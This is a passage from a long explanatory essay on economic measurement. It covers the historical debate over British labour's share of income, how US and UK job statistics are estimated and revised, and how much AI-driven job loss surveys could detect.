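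Crafts calculated labour's share in 1840 from its 1800 level of 55.8 per cent. Real pay had grown by a factor of 1.342 and output per worker by 1.264, so the 1840 share was 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.264, or 59.2 per cent.

The p in this formula has to be the GDP deflator, which measures the price of what the country produces, rather than consumer prices, which measure the price of what workers buy. The two diverged in Britain because the country exported large amounts of cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper, while its workers spent most of their money on food and rent. Crafts cites an index of export prices relative to import prices that fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840.

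In a hypothetical mill, weekly pay stays at ten shillings while each worker produces 25 per cent more cloth and the price of cloth falls by 20 per cent. The mill's earnings per worker and the share it pays in wages therefore stay the same. Meanwhile, food and rent become 10 per cent cheaper, which raises the workers' living standard by 11 per cent. A historian who put that 11 per cent into the formula, against output growth of 25 per cent, would wrongly conclude that the workers' share had fallen by about a ninth.

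Allen had little choice but to use consumer prices in 2009, because there was no yearly series of output prices for the period. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published one in 2015, and Crafts used it. The third column of the table shows how much of the disagreement comes from the price index. It applies the formula to Crafts's own pay and output series, but divides pay by consumer prices, as Allen did.

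| Labour's share of national income (%) | Allen (2009) | Crafts's data, consumer prices | Crafts (2020), output prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 48.3 | 55.9 | 59.0 |
| 1840 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 59.2 |
| 1850 | 47.4 | 56.1 | 65.3 |
| 1860 | 44.4 | 54.8 | 60.2 |

The choice of prices accounts for about 8 points of the 10-point gap between Allen's and Crafts's estimates for 1840, but only about 5 of the 16 points in 1860, so most of the 1860 gap must have other causes. One is the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840, which Allen put at 46 per cent. Crafts repeated the calculation from the same sources and got 39. Overstating output per worker by that much lowers labour's share by two or three points, enough to explain the rest of the gap in 1840 but not in 1860. The index numbers printed in Crafts's paper also give about 62 per cent for 1860, not 60.2,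 and this correction would move Crafts's figure further from Allen's.

Social tables, a different kind of evidence, make a large fall in labour's share look unlikely. Several writers at the time drew up these tables, which list how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. Dividing the workers' income by the total gives labour's share without a price index, because all the sums are in the money of a single year. Allen did this in later work, which Crafts cites, and found that labour's share was 56.6 per cent in 1798, 56.6 per cent in 1846 and 55.1 per cent in 1867. Like Crafts, Allen found no collapse, but these figures do not show the rise that Crafts found.

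The estimate of profits also depends on labour's share. Nobody can measure profits directly for every decade, so both historians took what was left of national income after wages and land rents. Every point that Allen removed from labour therefore went to capital, whose share rose from 25.9 per cent in 1800 to 47.1 per cent in 1860. This rise matters for Allen's argument in *Engels’ pause* (2009) that the owners of industry saved out of their growing incomes and that the resulting investment drove economic growth. On Crafts's figures, capital's share rose much less, from 25.9 to 31.3 per cent. Over the longer period from 1770, its gain roughly matched the loss to landowners, whose share fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent, while workers kept about the same share of a larger total.

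Both price indexes are correct for their own purpose. Adjusting wages for consumer prices shows whether workers could buy more, and adjusting them for output prices shows whether workers got their share of what they made. Between 1770 and 1850, real wages rose 65 per cent measured against output prices and 49 per cent measured against the prices of food, rent and clothes. Nobody had the data to distinguish the two measures year by year until 2015, more than 150 years after the events.

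### Filling the gaps in the records

Even historians who agree about what to measure have few surviving records for some years. Clark's collection has over 900 observations of labourers' wages for the 1890s but only three for the 1240s. Historians usually handle this with regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a job, such as its place, trade and date, adds to the pay. Clark's model for building craftsmen estimated separate effects for 29 crafts, about 510 towns and about 670 years. When a year has only a handful of records, its estimate depends heavily on them, so one well-paid mason in an expensive town can distort it.

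Paker and colleagues replaced this with a method that works backwards. They first trained a model on the most recent and best-documented years, using hundreds of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The model then predicted wages for an earlier year outside the training data. They moved back a year, added more records to the training data and repeated the process until they reached the Middle Ages. On years held out of the training data, the model's errors were 27 per cent smaller than those of an ordinary regression run in the same way.

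For some decades, the new estimates differ by more than 10 per cent from the Bank of England's standard series, which rests on Clark's. The biggest correction came from weighting by region. Many of Clark's records are from London, where pay was high, so treating them as typical of the country overstates national wages. Paker and colleagues estimated wages for each region and weighted them by population, which changed the estimates by up to 30 per cent between the mid-seventeenth and mid-eighteenth centuries. Craftsmen's real wages had appeared to rise after 1660 and collapse in the 1740s, and both changes had seemed to need explaining. The reweighted estimates show slow and steady growth instead.

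The new method has limits that affect detection. Paker and colleagues left a gap of several years between the training records and the year they wanted to predict, to avoid testing the model on its own training data. As a result, a sudden shock to wages shows up in the estimates four years away from its true date. They also kept the Bank of England's existing consumer price index, so better wage estimates did not resolve the dispute over prices.

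Paker and colleagues' smaller standard errors also leave out uncertainty about what the lost account books contained. They calculated these errors by bootstrapping, drawing 100 random samples from the surviving records and seeing how much the answer varied. This measures only how far the result depends on which surviving records happen to be in the sample. They acknowledge that the true average wage is unknowable.

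Feinstein's margins of error raise a similar difficulty. Feinstein estimated one gain in real earnings at 32 per cent, with a lower limit of 24 per cent and an upper limit of 39, which is an error of about 6 per cent of the final wage either way. The same proportional error would give a range of roughly 5 to 18 per cent for the 12 per cent rise that Feinstein's figures show between 1780 and 1840. Allen's 18 per cent is at the edge of that range. Humphries and Weisdorf's 35 per cent, Clark's 46.5 and any estimate in which real wages doubled are far outside it.

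So either the rival estimates are wrong or the margins of error are too narrow, and there is good reason to suspect the margins. They show how far off a result might be if the historian has chosen the right kind of evidence and made the right assumptions. They reflect little of the difference it makes when somebody else reasonably assumes 300 days of work a year instead of 250, or treats annual servants as typical instead of builders. Those choices affected the British estimates more than the errors within any one series did.

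### Thin archives and modern surveys

Some of these problems have largely gone. Statistical offices now ask employers and households about hours, so they do not have to infer the working year from the contracts of twenty farm servants. They have millions of wage records, while Clark had thirteen a year, and they know how many people live in each region. Prices are also much better documented. Even the first official British cost-of-living index drew on 5,500 retailers in 620 places, according to the Economics Observatory.

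Even with carefully collected prices, statisticians still had to choose weights. That first index used spending patterns from a 1904 survey, and the government did not replace it until 1947, when those patterns were more than 40 years old. Modern offices update the weights far more often, but they still have to decide whose spending to measure. The Economics Observatory notes that a consumer price index can cover everybody or only one group, such as low-income or retired households. The groups most at risk of losing pay may spend differently from the average household. For example, the real pay of a clerk who rents in an expensive city can fall in a year when real wages rose according to the national index.

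Definitions of pay also keep changing. British average earnings figures did not record bonuses before 1996, and in 1999 statisticians changed how they included them, according to MeasuringWorth's *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010*, which joins many sources into one series. The series fills gaps between 1870 and 1962 with the day wages of building workers. Somebody who downloads it may not notice that it measures different people at different dates.

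The difference between consumer and output prices is the problem most likely to recur, and AI could cause it in much the same way as cotton did. If AI made software, legal documents and customer service much cheaper to produce, output prices could fall quickly, but this would do little to lower the cost of living for workers who spend most of their money on housing, food and childcare. Suppose that over five years money pay rises by 10 per cent, consumer prices by 12 per cent, output prices by 4 per cent and output per worker by 6 per cent. Real pay has then fallen by about 2 per cent, while labour's share of national income has hardly moved. An economist would therefore detect harm by looking at living standards, but not by looking for a shift of income towards owners.

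## Publication delays and revisions in today's job figures

Statistical agencies publish their first job estimates before most of their records arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a fall of 6,000 jobs for November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The same release cut the earlier figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. September's gain fell from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The Bureau will revise the November figure in January and February 2027, and on its normal timetable it will not check the figure against a near-complete count of jobs until February 2028.

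### How the Bureau makes a monthly figure

To estimate an industry's employment from the payroll survey, the Bureau takes the workplaces that answered both this month and last month, works out the rate at which their combined employment grew or shrank, and applies that rate to last month's total for the industry (Decker, 2026, *Measuring Payroll Employment*). For example, if an industry had 100,000 jobs in May, and combined employment at the workplaces that answered in both months fell by 0.5 per cent, the starting estimate for June would be 99,500.

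That estimate misses firms that have just opened or closed. A new firm cannot enter the sample until at least a year after its first hire. A closed firm does not answer the survey, but neither do some open ones. The Bureau leaves both out of the growth rate, which amounts to assuming that their employment changed at the same rate as everyone else's. The jobs this wrongly keeps in the total for closed firms stand in for the missing jobs at new firms. In most years new firms create more jobs than this allows for, so the Bureau adds a forecast of the difference, from what it calls the birth-death model. If the forecast for June is 300 jobs, the estimate becomes 99,800.

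Seasonal adjustment comes last, and it can be much larger than the change the report announces. In January 2024, when shops let their Christmas staff go, payroll jobs fell by 2.8 million. The Bureau published a gain, since revised to 119,000, because jobs normally fall by even more in January. An error of 2 per cent in that expected fall would have changed the headline figure by about 60,000.

The birth-death model is the part of the jobs estimate most likely to go wrong when the economy turns. It uses about five years of records on firms opening and closing, which arrive six to nine months after the month they describe, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The forecast works well while firms open and close in their usual pattern. Suppose a downturn reaches the invented industry in June. Few firms open and many close, so the true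 contribution is a loss of 400 jobs instead of the forecast gain of 300. The Bureau would publish 99,800 when the right number was 99,100, and would repeat the error each month until the downturn showed up in the model's data. In a sharp recovery, the model misses jobs at new firms and the estimate is too low.

The forecast matters especially now because existing firms have hardly been growing. Decker calculates that it supplied more than 70 per cent of the private job growth that the Bureau published for the year to March 2025. Since the January 2026 figures, the model has also used the current month's growth rate among firms that answer the survey. An earlier trial of this method on April to October 2024 reduced the error by about 200,000 jobs, but Decker warns that the method may also amplify random movements in the survey. The model still doesn't measure new firms directly. If AI lets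 people start businesses with two employees instead of five, a forecast based mainly on the last five years will add too many jobs until the model catches up.

### Two early revisions and a yearly one

The Bureau revises each month's figure twice because many employers answer late, and it recalculates the seasonal factors each time. It could avoid these revisions only by waiting two months to publish. The revisions have grown. According to Decker, the first and third estimates of private employment differed by an average of 0.028 per cent between 2015 and 2019. In 2025 the average difference was 0.059 per cent, or about 80,000 jobs, and late answers accounted for over 90 per cent of it.

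After that the figure does not change until February, when the Bureau publishes the yearly benchmark revision. The Bureau spreads the error in its estimate for the previous March evenly over the eleven months before that March, assuming the error built up at a steady rate. For the months after March, it applies the survey's growth rates to the corrected level.

The Bureau publishes a preliminary estimate of the correction some months earlier, but does not change the official series until February. The table gives the last three corrections, before seasonal adjustment.

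| Jobs in March of | Preliminary correction | Final correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 (August 2024) | −598,000 (February 2025) |
| 2025 | −911,000 (September 2025) | −862,000 (February 2026) |
| 2026 | −79,000 (August 2026) | Due February 2027 |

The 2025 correction was the largest since 2009. It lowered the count of payroll jobs by 0.5 per cent, compared with an average correction of 0.2 per cent over the previous ten years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *CES Benchmark Announcement*, 2026). The preliminary 2026 figure, from the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), looks like a return to normal, but the preliminary figure for 2024 was off by 220,000 jobs.

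These corrections changed the job growth recorded for two years. In January 2025 the published figures showed that the United States had gained 2.23 million jobs during 2024. A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) lowered the gain to 2.0 million. The next benchmark, thirteen months after the year ended, lowered it to 1.46 million, according to the National Association of Home Builders (2026). That was more than a third below the January 2025 figure.

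The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month. The figure for January 2025 went from a gain of 111,000 to a loss of 48,000. The Home Builders' economists judged 2025 the weakest year for job growth outside a recession since 2003. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had expected the revision. "This does not remotely look like a healthy labor market," he said in a statement quoted by OPB's *U.S. unexpectedly adds 130,000 jobs in January after a weak 2025* (2026). The 181,000 is not final, because the Bureau has not yet corrected the months after March 2025. If it spreads the preliminary cut of 79,000 evenly over the first 12 of those months, about 59,000 will come off 2025, leaving a gain of roughly 120,000.

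The first job figures for early 2025 showed employers adding well over 150,000 jobs a month, which suggested that AI could not be doing much damage. The revised figures are lower and no longer support that conclusion, but they do not show that AI caused the weaker growth. The federal government alone lost 327,000 jobs between October 2024 and January 2026.

The benchmark is also slow and imprecise about timing. The error that the Bureau corrected in February 2026 began building up in April 2024, 22 months earlier. The Bureau learns how far the survey had drifted by March but does not use the count to work out when the drift occurred. If AI had led employers to cut 300,000 jobs in January 2025 alone and the survey had missed those cuts, the revised series would show a gradual loss starting the previous April, nine months too early. Decker points out that the original survey's month-to-month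 movements largely remain in the data permanently.

Outsiders can improve on the published job figures by using the quarterly counts as they appear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Benchmark Revisions* (2025), the Federal Reserve Banks of Dallas, Philadelphia and New York already do this. The Bureau considered correcting the national series every quarter, which it estimated in 2015 would cost $7.5 million a year. Some of its researchers found that this would improve accuracy, but the Bureau stopped the work in 2021 because every method it tried caused serious problems. One difficulty was that the quarterly counts have their own seasonal patterns and are also revised.

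### The 2008 recession as a test

The Bureau's first figures missed much of the recession that began in December 2007, even though it was much larger than any effect yet claimed for AI. That recession also destroyed jobs through firm closures and layoffs, the kinds of job loss that payroll statistics measure best.

| 2008 | First published | Current figure (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| August | −84,000 | −270,000 |
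| September | −159,000 | −450,000 |
| October | −240,000 | −480,000 |
| November | −533,000 | More than −700,000 |
| Whole year | −2.6 million | −3.6 million |

The first estimate for each month from January to August 2008 showed a loss of fewer than 100,000 jobs, which was within the margin of error at the time. The first estimate clearly outside that margin was September's, which the Bureau published on 3 October, ten months into the recession. It covered the pay period around 12 September, so it largely predates the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers on the 15th. Employers were already cutting jobs almost three times as fast as the estimate showed.

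A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end. It deliberately waits until the evidence is hard to dispute, and announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. The benchmark revision that removed about 900,000 jobs from the March 2009 figures came in February 2010, eight months after the recession ended. Decker finds that the birth-death model caused most of the large errors of that period, on average 82 per cent of the revisions for 2009, 2010 and 2012. Until 2011 the model's forecasts ran up to 21 months beyond the latest data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has updated it every quarter since.

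Congress approved tax rebates in February 2008 and longer unemployment benefits in June, when the published job losses were still small. Eight falls in employment in a row were stronger evidence than any one of them, and house prices and bank losses pointed the same way. Congress could respond early because a rebate helps a household whatever has gone wrong with the economy. A programme to retrain people whose work AI had taken over would require much more information.

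The comparison also makes the statistics look better than they are, because job losses of several hundred thousand a month eventually exceed any margin of error. If AI removed 20,000 jobs a month for three years, the total loss would be 720,000, which is serious but smaller than the error the survey accumulated in the year to March 2025.

### Weaker surveys

The forecast for new and closing firms was the main cause of the large revision in 2009. It accounted for an average of 34 per cent of the error in the large revisions for 2022, 2024 and 2025, and only 14 per cent in 2025. The 2025 share was lower partly because of the trial method, which the Bureau applied afterwards, so the forecasts published during 2024 were worse than the 14 per cent suggests. The rest of the error came from the survey, either because employers who did not answer were doing worse than those who did, or because employers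 reported different numbers to the survey and the insurance system.

The payroll survey's response rate, the share of sampled workplaces that supply data, fell from about 60 per cent before the pandemic to about 43 per cent in 2025. The Bureau has enlarged the sample from 300,000 workplaces in 2002 to about 622,000, according to *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026), a note from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. A larger sample reduces chance error, but it doesn't help if struggling firms are the ones that stop answering, because the struggling firms added to the sample won't answer either.

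Response rates have also fallen in the household survey. About nine in ten households responded in the early 2010s, compared with 64.3 per cent in January 2026, when winter storms disrupted interviews. The Bureau updates the survey's population totals every year, but there is no near-complete count of unemployed people to check the unemployment rate against, so an error in the rate could go undetected indefinitely.

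The household survey has no data for October 2025 because a federal government shutdown prevented the interviews. The Bureau could collect October payrolls from employers afterwards, since firms keep records, but it could not go back and ask people whether they had looked for work in a particular week. The unemployment rate for that month will stay blank, so October 2026 had no year-earlier figure to compare with. Researchers also follow individuals from one month's survey to the next to see how many moved from a job into unemployment. They lost two of those links, September to October and October to November, which makes it harder to study whether employers let more people go that autumn.

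#### Political pressure and budgets

In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau. The Bureau had just reported a gain of 73,000 jobs for July and cut its May and June figures by a combined 258,000, according to NTD's *Trump Names Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Bureau of Labor Statistics* (2026). Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the figures but gave no evidence, Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters. Later data support the report that led to the dismissal. After the February 2026 revision, the figures showed a gain of 64,000 jobs for July and a combined loss of 7,000 for May and June. The small preliminary correction for March 2026 suggests that, if anything, these figures are still slightly too high.

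Trump's first choice as successor, E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, drew criticism from economists across the political spectrum, and the White House withdrew the nomination. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the Bureau, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Matsumoto had said at a hearing in June that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data. According to Fox Business' *Trump picks veteran staffer to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*, staff economists compile the numbers without the commissioner's input. This makes direct tampering difficult.

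Budget cuts and loss of public trust are probably the larger risks. Heidi Shierholz, president of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, told Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that cuts had "knee-capped" the Bureau. In 2025 it stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, in Provo, Utah, and in Buffalo, New York, and collected fewer prices elsewhere, which weakens the index needed to calculate real wages. The household survey avoided a planned cut of about 5,000 households that year after Congress provided extra money. Households and most employers answer these surveys voluntarily. If people come to think the numbers are political, fewer may respond, and the figures would get worse even without interference.

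#### Britain's Labour Force Survey

The response rate of Britain's household survey, the Labour Force Survey, fell from close to 50 per cent in the early 2010s to about 17 per cent in 2023. That October the Office for National Statistics judged the results too unreliable to publish, and for several months it estimated unemployment from tax and benefit records instead. The survey returned in February 2024 with new weights and more interviewers, and the Office labelled its results "official statistics in development". In 2025 the Office was planning to switch to a mainly online replacement in late 2026 or in 2027, several years later than it had first intended.

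The monthly count from payroll-tax records continued throughout, but its early estimates also need revising, because employers have not yet filed all their returns and the Office has to estimate what is missing. In June 2025 the Office reported that the number of employees had fallen by 109,000 in May, which looked like the start of a slump. A month later it revised the fall to 25,000. The first estimate had exaggerated job losses, unlike the US errors of 2024, which hid weak hiring.

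### Losses recorded early and new work recorded late

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that early figures will exaggerate AI's harm to employment. When an established firm cuts staff, its payroll shrinks at once, but new work often begins with a founder who draws no salary, or with freelancers, and turns into payroll jobs only later. A government relying on payroll figures could mistake a delay in counting new jobs for a shortage of them.

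Both authors work at micro1, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. Their employer has an interest in the idea that AI creates work, particularly contract work that payroll statistics leave out. The paper does include its equations and parameter values, so readers can see where the results come from.

In their model, firms compare the cost of a worker doing a task with the cost of AI doing it, including the time someone spends checking the result. A firm uses AI when

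computing cost + (wage × hours of checking) ≤ wage × one hour

In the model, checking the AI's work takes 0.2 hours for a task that takes a person an hour. At a wage of $40 an hour, checking costs $8, so the firm switches to AI if the computing costs $32 or less. A task that needs $45 of computing stays with people. Esposito and Zhang then suppose that AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient. If the wage and the price of computing stayed the same, this would cut the $45 to $30 and move the task to AI. They also suppose that the main component of the effort a founder needs to start a new project falls by 25 per cent.

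Paid hours fall when tasks move to AI. They recover as existing products become cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people, and as founders eventually launch new products and hire. How far hours fall depends mainly on how fast sales of existing products can grow. If sales could grow instantly, total paid hours would drop by only 0.07 per cent. In the main version, sales take about three and a half years to close half the gap to their new level, because firms have to find customers and reorganise.

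With that delay, a sudden gain in efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent, and hours take about three years to recover. If the same gain arrives gradually over seven years, the largest fall is 0.23 per cent, shortly before the fourth year, and hours recover by the seventh. In the gradual case, firms and founders expand while tasks move to AI, so the hours gained nearly offset the hours lost.

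Esposito and Zhang then ask what a statistical agency would record if it counted lost hours immediately and new hours after a delay. They try average delays of one, two and three years. With an average delay of one year, about 63 per cent of new hours enter the statistics within twelve months. With an average delay of three years, only 28 per cent do.

| | True path | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 3-year delay |
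|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain: largest fall in hours | 4.58% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Sudden gain: years to recover | 3.1 | 7.2 | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Seven-year gain: largest fall in hours | 0.23% | 0.60% | 0.84% | 0.99% |
| Seven-year gain: years to recover | 6.9 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

In the sudden case, the delay barely changes the size of the fall but makes a three-year slump appear to last seven to fourteen years. In the gradual case, it makes a small dip look up to four times as deep. If jobs moved in step with hours, 0.23 per cent of US payrolls would be about 365,000 jobs and 0.99 per cent about 1.6 million, a large enough number that a legislature might well act on it.

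#### Testing the assumptions

The delays in the table are assumptions. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate how long a founder or freelancer usually takes to become an employee or hire one, so the table shows what effect a delay would have but doesn't establish that there is one.

The result also depends on the statistics recording losses on time. If an agency recorded losses with the same delay as gains, its figure for any month would be a weighted average of the true changes up to that month. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it, so the recorded fall could be late but not deeper than the real one. The exaggeration therefore comes entirely from recording losses and gains with different delays.

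In 2008 the payroll survey counted too many jobs because it recorded losses late and added jobs at new firms by forecast. The benchmark for March 2024 showed another overcount, of 2.1 per cent in the information industry, which includes software publishing, and 1.7 per cent in professional and business services. These errors would have made any damage from AI in those industries look smaller than it was. But the survey had counted too few information jobs in each of the six years from 2017 to 2022. Esposito and Zhang are mostly concerned with work outside payrolls, which no benchmark can check, but the household survey counts freelancers as employed and should pick up much of it.

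Esposito and Zhang's seven-year scenario starts with GPT-2, a language model of February 2019 that few businesses used. They note that 45 per cent of employed adults were using generative AI for work by the second quarter of 2026. That was three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the simulations, a gain spread over five years produces a dip of 0.40 per cent, and one spread over two years produces a dip of 1.09 per cent. Using AI at work does not necessarily make people more efficient, so the shorter period may also be wrong, but the seven-year scenario's dip of a quarter of a percent is towards the small end of the plausible range.

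Wages in the model adjust freely, and in the sudden scenario they fall by about 9 per cent in real terms overnight, which is one reason firms expand again so soon. Employers seldom cut pay that fast, so in practice more of the shock would probably fall on jobs. The model also has a single household that owns every firm and recovers part of its lost wages as profits, so a change in how income is distributed cannot harm anyone in the model. In practice, the people who lose work may not be the ones who later find it, as happened to the hand-spinners of the Industrial Revolution.

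Even the recovery depends on a guess about how much leisure people choose as they grow richer. If people have a stronger preference for leisure, hours worked have not recovered 25 years after the sudden shock. Esposito and Zhang rightly treat this as compatible with higher living standards, but it would look the same in a payroll series as people failing to find work.

Their own test compares 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026, using records that cover nearly all employers and so avoid the survey's errors. Job growth in industries more exposed to AI was no different, within the margin of error. They acknowledge that this result fits both the gradual scenario and AI having no effect on payrolls. The data seem to rule out a sudden fall of 4.6 per cent. A dip of 0.23 per cent would be about the size of an average benchmark revision, so the monthly payroll survey could not reliably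 show it.

The best support for Esposito and Zhang's view comes from the Census Bureau's count of businesses with no employees, which rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. They convert the increase into about 1.3 million payroll jobs by dividing the businesses' receipts by average pay. That estimate is too high, because receipts include money spent on expenses, such as a decorator's paint, and most of these businesses are part-time, as they note. The count doesn't connect the increase to AI. But it shows that a large amount of work can appear outside payrolls in a single year, and that official statistics are slow to record it. The Census Bureau published the 2024 count on 29 September 2026, almost 21 months after the year ended.

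## How large a harm must be before a survey shows it

Economists usually call an estimate statistically significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce an estimate that far out only about 5 per cent of the time. Esposito and Zhang's comparison of 72 industries fell short of that threshold, as have most comparisons of workers more and less exposed to AI. Such results are consistent with no effect, but they may also be consistent with a serious loss of jobs.

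### What a non-significant result rules out

Researchers usually show which values are consistent with the data by giving a 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (Tan, 2026) compares two invented studies of an outcome for which effects start to matter at about 0.1. Both estimates are close to zero and neither is significant. The first study's interval, from −0.02 to 0.04, rules out every effect large enough to matter, and Tan calls this result a bounded null. Tan calls the second a vacuous null because its interval runs from −0.45 to 0.48 and readers learn little from it. A table that marks only which results are significant does not distinguish between the two.

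Studies that report no effect often cannot rule out a meaningful one. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald re-examined 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from leading economics journals. For the average claim, 36 to 63 per cent of the supporting estimates failed a lenient test of whether the effect was negligible.

Abadie (2018) argues in *On Statistical Non-Significance* that a non-significant result can also be very informative. In a very large dataset, almost any real effect produces a significant estimate, so a non-significant one is strong evidence that the effect is close to zero. Interpreting a null result about AI therefore requires knowing how likely the data were to reveal a harm if one existed.

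### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a dataset would usually show to be different from zero, and "usually" conventionally means 80 per cent of the time. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains where the number comes from. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push half of all estimates below the mark, and researchers would miss the effect half the time. To be caught 80 per cent of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

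minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For a simple comparison of two groups, the standard error depends on how much the outcome varies from person to person (σ) and on the number of people in each group:

standard error = σ × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

Suppose 4 per cent of workers are unemployed, which makes σ about 0.196. A researcher wants to know whether unemployment is higher among workers exposed to AI.

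| Exposed workers surveyed | Other workers surveyed | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.65 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.62 | 1.7 |

A survey needs four times as many people to detect a gap half as large. Adding people to the comparison group soon stops helping, because the size of the smaller group limits precision. If that smaller group shrinks to a quarter of its size, the smallest detectable harm roughly doubles, so studying a narrower group helps only if the harm is more than twice as concentrated there.

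The formula also assumes that each person adds independent information. Workers in the same occupation tend to gain or lose together, so a hundred paralegals provide much less evidence about AI than a hundred independent workers would. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs policy experiments, gives an example in which people come in groups of 50 and only 7 per cent of the variation is between groups. This grouping doubles the minimum detectable effect.

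Pooling twelve monthly samples would cut the standard error by a factor of about 3.5 if the samples were independent. The actual reduction is smaller because the household survey interviews the same households several times over 16 months. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*, two samples are independent only if they are at least 17 months apart. If the harm is growing, pooling also averages the latest months with earlier ones when it was smaller. For a harm that grows steadily from nothing, the average since it began is half its current size.

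Even the national unemployment rate, which uses the whole sample, must change by a fairly large amount before the change is statistically significant. In September 2025 a monthly change had to reach 0.21 percentage points to be significant at the 90 per cent level, the standard the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses. Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were large enough to be significant. A true rise of 0.21 points would show up as significant only about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of being detected, the rise would have to be about 0.32 points, or more than half a million people. Changes over longer periods are easier to detect. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) examined three-month changes and found three separate episodes of significant increases between 2023 and 2025.

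The smallest change the survey can detect has been getting larger. The survey has the same 60,000 households as in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61 per cent, and fewer of those households answer. In a 2026 report to Congress, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that detecting a change of 0.18 points now takes two months of data, up from one month 20 years ago. Fewer than 50 changed answers can move the published rate by a tenth of a point.

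### Unemployment among exposed workers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the few studies of AI and jobs to include an estimate of the smallest effect it could detect. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026) gave each occupation an "observed exposure" score, which is roughly the share of its working time spent on tasks that people already use Claude for. Tasks Claude does on its own count in full, and tasks it helps someone with count as half. Computer programmers score 75 per cent, while cooks and bartenders score zero. Massenkoff and McCrory then used the household survey to track the gap in unemployment between the quarter of workers with the highest scores and the 30 per cent with scores of zero. The gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT. They judged that they could have detected a change of about one percentage point, but called this figure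 "merely a ballpark estimate".

They compared that limit with two severe cases, either of which would be obvious. In one, the most exposed 10 per cent of all workers lose their jobs, which raises unemployment in the most exposed quarter from 3 to 43 per cent. In the other, a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment in that quarter doubles from 3 to 6 per cent.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, repeated the comparison with data up to January 2026 and found that the gap had widened by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.58. Dividing the interval's width of 0.73 points by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives a standard error of about 0.19. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.19, or a little over half a point. This calculation uses only the standard error. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog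 warns against the common alternative of calculating how likely the study was to detect an effect as large as its own estimate. That calculation restates the significance test, so every non-significant result looks as if it came from a weak study.

Half a point is about half Anthropic's limit and small compared with the rise in a recession. A quarter of American workers is about 40 million people, so half a point is around 200,000 more people out of work. The half point is an average over more than three years. If AI's effect had grown steadily, unemployment in the exposed group would have to be about a full point higher by the end, or 400,000 more people out of work, for the average to reach half a point.

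Unemployment is also an insensitive measure of lost jobs. Meng and Chen assumed that jobs disappear at a steady rate, that a quarter of the losses put somebody into unemployment, and that 45 per cent of the unemployed find a job or stop looking each month. The extra unemployed in an average month would then equal only 2.8 per cent of the jobs lost so far, so half a point of extra unemployment would mean that nearly a fifth of the exposed group's jobs had gone. This surely understates the method's sensitivity, because people would stay unemployed for much longer than usual in a wave of layoffs that large. The assumptions are more reasonable for a slow loss of jobs in otherwise normal times, and in that case a flat unemployment gap is weak evidence that few jobs have gone.

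Massenkoff and McCrory also acknowledge that their comparison would show nothing if unemployment rose equally for all workers. They say it would miss much of a slowdown in hiring too, because many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation recorded in the survey, and others drop out of the labour force.

### If all the time saved became lost jobs

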